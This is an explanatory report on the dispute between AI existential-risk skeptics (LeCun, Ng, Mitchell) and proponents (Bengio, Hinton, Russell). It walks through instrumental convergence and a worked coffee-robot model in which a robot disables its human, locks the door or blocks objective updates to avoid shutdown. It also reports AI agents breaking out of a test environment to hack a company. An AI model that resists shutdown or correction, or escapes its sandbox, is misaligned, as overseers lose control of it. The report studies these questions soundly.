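# Prominent machine learning researchers who remain unpersuaded by arguments for AI existential risk

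## The researchers, the claim they reject, and how the dispute grew

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Machine learning researchers disagree sharply about this risk, even within the small group who developed deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies current AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for that work. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end humanity. LeCun thinks they are wrong and has not changed his mind after years of argument, much of it with Bengio.

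In this report, a skeptic is a researcher who thinks existential risk from AI is negligible or does not deserve priority now, and a proponent is one who thinks it is real enough to deserve priority now. Neither side has persuaded the other, so any explanation of why the arguments failed has to cover both.

### The people

LeCun is a professor at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta for years before leaving in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Smith (2025) reported that the company aims to build "world models", systems that model how the physical world behaves. According to Brown University (2026), LeCun sees essentially no path to human-level intelligence through large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind current chatbots and agents. His company has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative, so he has a financial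 interest in that judgment, but he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover long before the company existed.

Andrew Ng helped start the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, and teaches at Stanford. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who now run Anthropic and OpenAI, worked with him early in their careers. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has worked on AI and human cognition for four decades (Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, 2026) and writes for general readers as well as specialists. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, plays a smaller part in the dispute, mainly as LeCun's co-author.

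Among those who argue that AI poses an existential risk, Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Both came to this view after careers spent building the technology. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has worked in AI for more than 40 years and co-wrote its standard textbook. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

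### The argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for existential risk from AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Among later versions, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* has two premises, a version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has four, and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has six. Most of what they share fits into five steps.

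1. People will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at work that confers power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. At the far end lies superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Companies and governments have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a high level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.
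3. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, is difficult. Designers cannot state exactly what they want, much as King Midas could not, and a flawed system may look good enough to release.
4. Very different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, a claim that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A system that someone has switched off cannot achieve anything, so a capable planner has reason to stay on, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged, whatever those goals are. A misaligned system would therefore resist correction.
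5. If such systems are capable enough, or numerous enough, they win that contest, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves its own intelligence, becomes better at making further improvements, and soon far surpasses humans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its reconstruction, while Carlsmith puts much less weight on it. A skeptic who shows that self-improvement will be slow has therefore answered the first version but left most of Carlsmith's intact.

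Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of catastrophe is the product

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5).

He put the result at roughly 5 percent by 2070, and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Because the probabilities are multiplied, people can reach very different results without disagreeing sharply about any one premise. Someone who gives every premise 80 percent arrives at 26 percent, while someone who gives each 50 percent arrives at 1.6 percent.

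### Four ways of being unpersuaded

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts objections to the argument into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. LeCun, Ng and Mitchell mainly object that dangerous AI is far off, that engineers will build it safely, that nobody has shown a concrete path to extinction, and that the topic draws attention away from present harms.

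LeCun's main objection is that the machines in question are still too far off. During an online debate in October 2019 he wrote that until somebody has the beginnings of a design for autonomous, seriously intelligent machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a line that heads The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019). His point is partly that engineers make a machine safe by working on its design, and there was no design to work on. That objection will no longer apply once such a design exists, and LeCun is working toward one. He wants systems that use a model of the world to predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. Carlsmith defines the dangerous kind of system partly by that same ability, so LeCun also needs to show that the machines he hopes to build will be safe.

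In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and does not supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection built that instinct into them. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argued, so they have no such instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them. They added that even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun has since proposed objective-driven AI, a design in which a system plans its actions to satisfy explicit objectives and built-in guardrails.

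LeCun and Zador come close to stating the orthogonality thesis, but they deny that a machine would seek to survive or dominate without an instinct to do so. Proponents reply that instrumental convergence doesn't depend on instinct, since a machine with any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The two sides disagree about whether that reason shows up in real systems and whether designers can reliably remove it, and the answers would change people's minds about the larger dispute.

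Mitchell also expects advanced AI to be safe, but for nearly the opposite reason. In an April 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell called the extinction claim very unlikely and speculative, and did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis, so a reply to LeCun's argument does not answer Mitchell's.

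Ng asks how AI would cause human extinction. He responded to the 2023 extinction warnings by saying that he did not see any "meaningful risk" and "I don't get it", as Fox Business reported in *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told the US Senate that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and that it has attracted "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". He put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century, as Constantin recalled in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

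Cappelen and colleagues think that putting the odds of disaster at one in 10 million takes an unreasonable degree of confidence. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful systems have goals that leave people unharmed, or people can detect and disable those with harmful goals. Disaster would happen only if all four failed. If the four contributed equally to those odds, each would have to fail less than 2 percent of the time, even in cases where the earlier ones had already failed.

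But Cappelen and colleagues openly say that their framework shifts the burden of proof onto the skeptic, and Ng has no obligation to accept that. Someone who doubts that a threat exists does not normally have to list the ways of surviving it. Cappelen and colleagues also choose not to analyze exactly how AI would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, an engineered virus or slow economic displacement. They think the general argument holds without that detail, but Ng objects to the argument because the detail is missing.

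Mitchell's other main complaint is that a focus on extinction takes attention away from what matters now. LeCun and Zador wrote much the same in 2019, pointing to AI weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality. Swoboda and colleagues set out a formal version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk distracts from real harms by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debate, allowing companies to steer discussion toward the future, and drawing legislators' attention there too. They found no evidence that such talk drives investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral source, although its point about ChatGPT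 seems right.

The distraction objection is compatible with all five steps of the argument, since a researcher could grant a real chance of catastrophe and still think other problems should come first. Better evidence about the size of the risk might do less to change that researcher's mind than evidence that the risk and those other problems do not compete for attention and money.

Ng also suspects a commercial motive. He told the Senate that large companies stoke fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. This is called regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. It may well explain some corporate warnings, but it explains those of Bengio and Russell, who are university professors, less well. In either case, the motive doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

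### From 2019 to late 2026

- **September and October 2019.** LeCun and Zador publish their article, and LeCun defends its thesis in a long online exchange with Bengio, Russell and others.
- **April 2021.** Carlsmith completes his report.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and public interest in AI surges.
- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
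- **May 2023.** Hinton announces his departure from Google. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, releases the Statement on AI Risk.
- **June 2023.** Ng publicly asks to talk with people who fear extinction, and LeCun and Mitchell face Bengio and Tegmark in the Munk Debate in Toronto.
- **October 2023.** LeCun urges experts who doubt the extinction threat to speak up, and Bengio takes issue with him on Facebook, an exchange covered in The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*.
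- **December 2023.** Bengio and Russell submit statements to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Ng gives senators his contrary view the same month.
- **Late 2025.** LeCun leaves Meta.
- **May to July 2026.** OpenAI's AI agents, under test in an isolated environment, find a way onto the internet and hack the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun and Bengio also hold a second long written exchange during 2026.
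- **September 2026.** Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns with a warning about extinction that draws 150 million views. Ng calls such warnings "much more science fiction than science".
- **October and November 2026.** LeCun tells Forlini, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), that he is not worried "at all". Bengio tells CBS News (2026) that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

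In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* turned a quarrel among specialists into a public division. The signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. The statement's short preface explains that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a brief text with many names would show them how many others shared their concern.

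The statement's brevity made it easy to sign but limits what anyone can infer from it. Signatories did not commit to a probability, a date or a mechanism. A missing name also does not show why a researcher declined to sign. The researcher might have thought the risk was tiny, or real but less urgent than a pandemic, or might have thought the company executives on the list looked self-interested.

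### What would count as persuasion

Researchers can show publicly that they have changed their minds by stating a new belief, giving a different probability, or changing their research agenda or policy position. In 2023 Hinton, who had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, shortened his estimate to 20 years or less and left his job at Google to talk about the danger. Carlsmith, already a proponent of the risk arguments, made a smaller change when he raised his probability from 5 to over 10 percent. By contrast, Constantin found that Ng's wording had barely changed in three years.

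The signs do not always appear together. LeCun works on guardrails for future AI systems, which looks like a safety agenda, yet he rejects the risk that leads others to take up such work. A skeptic can also drop one objection and keep the conclusion, for instance by conceding that powerful AI is near while insisting that engineers will control it. A count of people for and against would not show that change of mind.

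People convinced in private leave no public record. The Center for AI Safety thought enough worried researchers were reluctant to speak that the problem needed a remedy, and an employee of an AI company who has quietly stopped believing in the danger may have as much reason to stay silent. The researchers with the fullest records have defended one position in public for years, and they are probably among the least likely to abandon it.

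## What each side means by intelligence

LeCun, Mitchell, Russell and Bengio use "intelligence" to mean different things, and each meaning makes a different step of the risk argument look obvious or absurd. Part of their dispute is therefore about vocabulary, but much of it would remain if they agreed on a definition.

### Competence at reaching goals

Proponents mostly define intelligence by results. In a standard definition from 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe it as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't specify which goals. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, compares a machine's goal to the address a passenger gives a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not stop it from accepting addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, reinforcement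 learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can use any reward signal.

The orthogonality thesis follows almost directly from this definition, and Russell calls it "just a given" for engineers who build AI in the usual way. Because the definition leaves goals out, it implies that a highly capable system with terrible goals is possible, but it can't be used to predict which goals real systems will have. Whether people are likely to build a capable system with terrible goals depends on how difficult alignment is.

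Bengio applies a similarly practical test to thinking. Before the Munk Debate in June 2023, an interviewer for The Hub asked him whether chatbots think or merely produce results that look like thought. He answered that he didn't know whether the interviewer was thinking either. He said the only objective evidence was that the systems solve puzzles that seem to require thinking, including some they were never trained on. He compared the systems' abilities to human intuition and thought the systems still lacked deliberation.

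Hinton holds that LLMs already understand what they read. If he is right, powerful AI is probably closer than the skeptics expect. But the argument for existential risk doesn't depend on his claim, because its first step concerns what AI systems can do. A system that could plan better than every human strategist would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

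LeCun's definition of intelligence is close to Russell's. LeCun describes it as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. But he disputes instrumental convergence because he thinks machines will lack the drives evolution gave humans unless somebody builds them in.

That premise is plausible, but it does not follow that the machines won't seek power. Russell, answering LeCun by name in 2019, wrote that self-preservation would arise anyway as a subgoal, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". A little algebra shows when that holds. Suppose that a system will reach its goal with probability *p* if it keeps running and *q* if someone switches it off, that it assigns the goal a value *V*, and that resisting has a cost *c*. Resisting is then the better plan whenever

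(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*.

That condition does not require fear, ambition or testosterone, which LeCun and Zador linked to dominance-seeking in their Scientific American article. Even a robot sent to fetch coffee can meet it, an example LeCun and Russell debated in 2019.

The same condition shows where the proponents' inference can fail. A system that plans only a few moves ahead, or has no representation of its own off switch, never makes the comparison. A weak, closely watched system faces a high *c*, so it does better by complying. Designers might also find a goal that shutdown would serve as well as continued operation, making *q* as high as *p*. Russell's claim that a machine will have such subgoals "anyway" is too strong for these systems, though it fits the far-sighted planners in the risk argument.

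LeCun separately claims that engineers will build machines to be subservient, which amounts to denying that alignment is especially difficult. This claim depends on work that nobody had done when he made it. He told The Hub that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built" and so did not know whether it worked. His objection to instrumental convergence fails as stated, and most of his case rests on confidence in future engineering.

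He supports that confidence by observing that the smartest people seldom want to lead. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he also likened future AI systems to a research staff cleverer than its director, and said that "we will still be their boss". Both observations are fair, but they compare people with other people. Russell compares humans with chimpanzees, which survive because humans allow it. A research director's authority also comes from an institution the staff depend on, and it isn't clear what would play that role for a superintelligence.

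The claim that AI has not evolved is also disputed. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry defends the view that AI wants "nothing much" against a group of biologists and AI scholars who warn about "evolvable AI". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote with Goldfeder, Wyder and others, describes market competition as a kind of selection that also acts on AI systems. Customers might select for obedience, as dog breeders did. That would support LeCun's conclusion, but with a different argument from the one he made in 2019.

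### Intelligence that includes common sense

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) rejects the orthogonality thesis, drawing on research into embodied cognition. This research suggests that people ground even abstract concepts in perception, action and emotion. Human intelligence seems to be one integrated system, in which common sense, emotions, desires and a sense of self may be inseparable.

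Mitchell had already applied this view to AI risk in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), a reply to Russell. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. Mitchell answered that a machine with general intelligence would develop its objectives by living in human society, and that "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper how it pursued them. If she is right, aligning such a machine would be far easier.

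Mitchell admitted "I can't prove it", and the evidence is thin for so large a conclusion, since it comes only from humans, whose way of thinking may not be the only one. Mitchell also doubted that a machine could match human flexibility while keeping a computer's speed and precision, and quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's guess that a thinking computer might be unable to add fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents working together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Mitchell could reply that these agents still lack general intelligence, but they combine mathematical invention with the ability to run in thousands of copies, a combination that the 2019 argument gave little reason to expect.

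Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out after the Munk Debate that "common sense" covers both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and values, such as that it is wrong to murder a friend to take his belongings. Somebody can have an excellent grasp of facts, know exactly what other people consider wrong, and still not care. Byrnes gives high-functioning sociopaths as an example.

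This affects whether we can infer that a system that understands our intent will act on it. A system could learn what people want and use that knowledge to serve them, but it could equally use it to flatter them or to predict how they will try to stop it. Russell had made much the same reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the harm it was causing. Russell answered that the program may well understand the harm, but its objective gives it no reason to care.

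Mitchell's objection does succeed against a cruder story, in which a superintelligence turns the Earth into paperclips because it took an instruction too literally. Proponents who tell the story that way invite the reply that such a machine would be stupid. In the stronger version, the machine understands that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips, but does it anyway because its training gave it a different goal.

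Mitchell's view still has some merit. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, not which are likely. A system that learns from human writing and feedback might well absorb human values along with the facts, though someone would have to check that for each system. But Mitchell's list of attributes that may be inseparable from intelligence includes desires and "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". If general intelligence comes with these, LeCun's highly intelligent machine without human-like drives is impossible, and a machine that resists control becomes easier to imagine.

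Mitchell told The Hub that current AI systems are tools and have no desires. She also warned against attributing minds to them. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had prompted the model toward the idea and typed everything in. In 2021 she had called words such as "understand" and "goal" wishful mnemonics, computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for program labels that name an ability the programmer has yet to demonstrate. Her warning is a good reason to be careful with Hinton's claim about understanding, but it is a weaker reply to instrumental convergence, since a chess program defends its king whether or not anyone thinks it has desires.

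### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that humans seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are missing. For example, he said, they are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search enough possible moves.

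Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thought the human brain came close. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

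LeCun's side answered in the February 2026 paper, in which Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even if the brain could learn anything in theory, its limited memory, time and attention confine it to a tiny fraction of the possible problems. The arithmetic supports them, since even with only ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^(2^10), or about 10^308, different rules for turning each combination into a yes-or-no answer. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem, so a method does well only by suiting a particular class of problems.

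Hassabis had already accepted the practical limits, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a very wide range of skills. Much of the disagreement is about whether that range should be called "general". The rest is an engineering question about whether to build one broad system or many specialized ones.

The risk argument requires only that AI outperform the best humans at work that confers power, so none of this refutes it. Humans came to dominate the planet with the kind of intelligence that LeCun calls specialized. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new target for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. A system that met this definition would exceed what the first step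 of the risk argument requires.

Goldfeder and colleagues' preference for specialized AI gives the skeptics only limited support. An AI that only predicts how proteins fold has little opportunity to act against its operators, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not make a safety argument. They also count a single large model as specialized if it routes different tasks to different internal parts, and they recommend combining specialized modules with world models that support planning. Such a combination is the kind of system that worries proponents of the risk arguments.

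### The limits of LLMs

LeCun's doubts about LLMs are a different matter, because they concern how soon powerful AI will arrive and what it will be made of. One of his arguments is a piece of arithmetic, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, at about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 2 megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerve:

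16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

The child has therefore taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text, and LeCun concludes that text will never be enough. The arithmetic is correct but only weakly supports his conclusion. One moment of vision closely resembles the next, so counting bytes greatly overstates how much a child learns from seeing. People born blind receive none of this data and are no less intelligent. Leading models also train on images.

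Another argument is that errors accumulate. If every token has a chance *e* of making an answer irreparably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at one in a thousand and *n* at 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun used this formula in a 2024 lecture, and Goldfeder and colleagues repeat the claim that errors grow exponentially with length. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't go back and fix them. A long proof is a severe test because one bad step can ruin it, and AI systems passed this test several times in 2026. Besides the Navier–Stokes problem, they settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when a mathematical map can be reversed that had been open since 1939, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Token errors therefore no longer prevent long and exact work, at least where a system can check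 its steps.

LeCun partly answered this when he told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and that proofs and programs are special because a computer can check them. He may be right, but the risk argument doesn't assume that AI systems will be pure LLMs. By October 2026 he was granting that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics, and he based his case on AI's limits in the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said that no robot can do a new task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

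This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it gives the skeptics less support, since a system can do science, strategy and persuasion largely through a computer. Clumsiness in the physical world matters more at the last step of the argument, where AI has to prevail over humanity, because a system that still needs people to run its power stations would struggle to eliminate them.

LeCun's forecasts have not done well so far. In June 2023 he bet that LLMs of the current type would disappear within five years. The Financial News (2025) reported that in October 2025 he again gave them five years, which moved the date from 2028 to 2030. Neither deadline has passed, but LLMs still dominate the field near the end of 2026. LeCun also told The Hub that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if they reached human-level intelligence, so if he is wrong about their limits, he loses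 his main reason for not worrying about them.

Even if he is right, the risk argument could still hold, because it is about what AI research will produce by any method, not only LLMs. If LLMs had no chance of reaching human level and three other independent approaches had a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Hassabis doubts that current systems are close to human level but still takes the risk seriously. At Davos in January 2026 he called them "nowhere near" human-level AI, according to Fortune (2026). A few months later he said human-level AI was possible within five years, as The Decoder reported, and he had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

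Mitchell's doubts extend beyond LLMs. In 2019 she expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". In 2021 she described a long history of failed predictions, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would do any human work within 20 years. This history is a good reason to distrust confident timelines, including confident claims that human-level AI is a century away.

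LeCun told Manyika that there was "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in every domain, and he is trying to make that happen sooner. In October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which, they say, a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). If the result holds up, it supports LeCun's case against LLMs and makes it more likely that somebody will build the machines that proponents fear.

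## Two exchanges between LeCun and Bengio, 2019 and 2026

LeCun and Bengio discussed AI risk in a long Facebook thread in the autumn of 2019. Bengio was still undecided and acted mainly as a moderator, while Russell argued the case against LeCun. By February 2026, when LeCun wrote a short post disputing what Bengio had said at a summit in Delhi, Bengio had become a proponent of the arguments for AI risk. He told the interviewer Marina Mogilko that in 2023 he realized AI was on a course that could be very dangerous for humanity (transcript published by The Singju Post).

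### The 2019 thread

On September 26, 2019, LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and Zador had just published in Scientific American. They wrote that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". Researchers replied at length, and Ben Pace collected their comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

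A commenter named Elliot Olds raised instrumental convergence first. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it making money. Russell turned the point into a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions and collects rewards. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's optimal plan is to press the button. Russell said that nobody could address this point, because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

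When Bengio asked him to respond, LeCun wrote that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The robot's drive to preserve itself would end once it delivered the coffee, he said, and people could then turn it off. Designers would build safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add new ones when a machine misbehaved in an unforeseen way. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine or use a specialized defensive AI against it.

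In the first of these replies, LeCun concedes Russell's point for as long as the task lasts, and many useful tasks, such as trading stocks, have no natural end. His case therefore depends mostly on the safeguards.

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the best plan. He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because other people will retaliate, and that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered, with some sarcasm, that his claim was about the model as he defined it, and that changing the model did not refute the claim. He added that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

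### The coffee robot in numbers

A numerical example shows how much each of them had right. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and that *p*, now the probability that the human switches the robot off first, is 0.05. Leaving the human alone has an expected value of 0.95 and disabling the human has a value of 1, so the robot disables the human. It would do the same for any *p* above zero.

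LeCun's safeguard amounts to a penalty *c* for harming someone. Zador's retaliation is a probability *q* that other people stop the robot before it delivers. Disabling the human is now worth 1 − *q* − *c*, so it pays only if

1 − *q* − *c* > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > *c* + *q*.

With *c* at 0.04 and *q* at 0.03, disabling the human is worth 0.93, and the robot does better by leaving the human alone. LeCun wrote in the thread that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in objectives, and in this case he is right. The robot has only 0.05 to gain from disabling the human, so a modest penalty outweighs it. But if the human is already reaching for the switch, *p* is close to 1, and the penalty has to be nearly as large as the value of the coffee.

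Now suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, which keeps the human away from the switch. The designer never thought of this, so it carries no penalty, and few people retaliate over a locked door. With *q* at 0.01, locking the door is worth 0.99, so the robot locks it. The penalty for disabling people makes no difference, because the robot picks whichever method has the lowest *c* + *q*. If there are 100 such methods and a designer has an independent 99 percent chance of penalizing each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

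Zador's force field was a method of this kind. He offered it as a harmless alternative to killing, but it would have left people unable to stop the machine.

So Russell and LeCun disagreed about whether designers can list every harmful action, or recover after they miss one. LeCun relied on recovery, arguing that people could always update the objective. But a robot that locks doors would score worse on its current objective after an update that forbids locking them. If it plans far enough ahead, it has the same reason to block the update as to block the switch. LeCun wrote that a disaster would require an objective that was "(somehow)" impossible to modify, and a robot blocking updates is one way that could happen.

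### Facebook's objective and Bengio's summary

The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that did not share human values. "That's what we are doing, all the time," Russell replied, and gave the example of social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved his point, because LeCun had said that people would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine, and Facebook had put one into a system that reached billions of people.

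LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that Facebook had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared, much as governments amend laws. The episode supports Russell's claim that clever engineers release systems with bad objectives, and LeCun's claim that they can replace those objectives afterwards. It offers little evidence about a system that resists such changes, because Facebook's software could not resist them.

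Midway through the thread, Bengio wrote that the dispute came down to whether people could handle misaligned machines. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would learn to. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not. With about 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction corresponds to 7.7 million expected deaths.

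This looked like a possible crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Zador agreed with much of the summary, and LeCun commented on two other parts of it. Neither said whether 99.9 percent was a fair estimate of his confidence, and Russell did not say what figure would satisfy him.

In a more technical exchange, LeCun suggested that if AI systems became clever enough to defeat human attempts to set their objectives, equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives instead. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to detect them. Bengio replied that systems that judge others in this way tend to be biased. A generator that trains against a fixed discriminator ends up producing a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts.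 Similarly, the coffee robot finds the one action that nobody penalized. LeCun did not answer this point.

Near the end, LeCun listed what he thought both sides accepted: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective, must do so when bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to do it through training. He still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something both uncorrectable and powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio answered that as systems grow more powerful, they get better at exploiting a flawed objective and each mistake does more harm, which leaves less time to react.

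### The missing question of probability

Alex Turner, who was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically at the time, later criticized the whole thread as confused. He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best plan, given their beliefs about its objective, or how likely training is to produce such behavior. Russell had described one robot in one model, and Zador had asserted that cases like it almost never arise, but neither offered a way to estimate how common they are.

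Turner and his colleagues cite the thread in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), where they prove that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For example, suppose that a robot ends up in one final state if someone switches it off, and can reach any of nine others if it stays on. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the best, staying on is optimal 90 percent of the time.

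That figure assumes that someone picks the objective at random, whereas LeCun argues that engineers will pick it carefully. The theorem also describes optimal behavior, which real systems may not reach, though in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner tries to extend the theory to what systems actually learn. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power but doubts that it predicts much.

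Turner has since moved some way toward the skeptics. In his 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he argued that there was no good evidence that future LLMs would become an existential risk without anyone directing them toward a large-scale task. He still worried about people turning LLMs into agents and giving them such tasks.

### The 2026 exchange

By 2026 Bengio had his own design to defend, which he calls Scientist AI. He and his colleagues had proposed it a year earlier in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and he was developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compared it to the laws of physics, which make predictions possible but have no preference about what happens.

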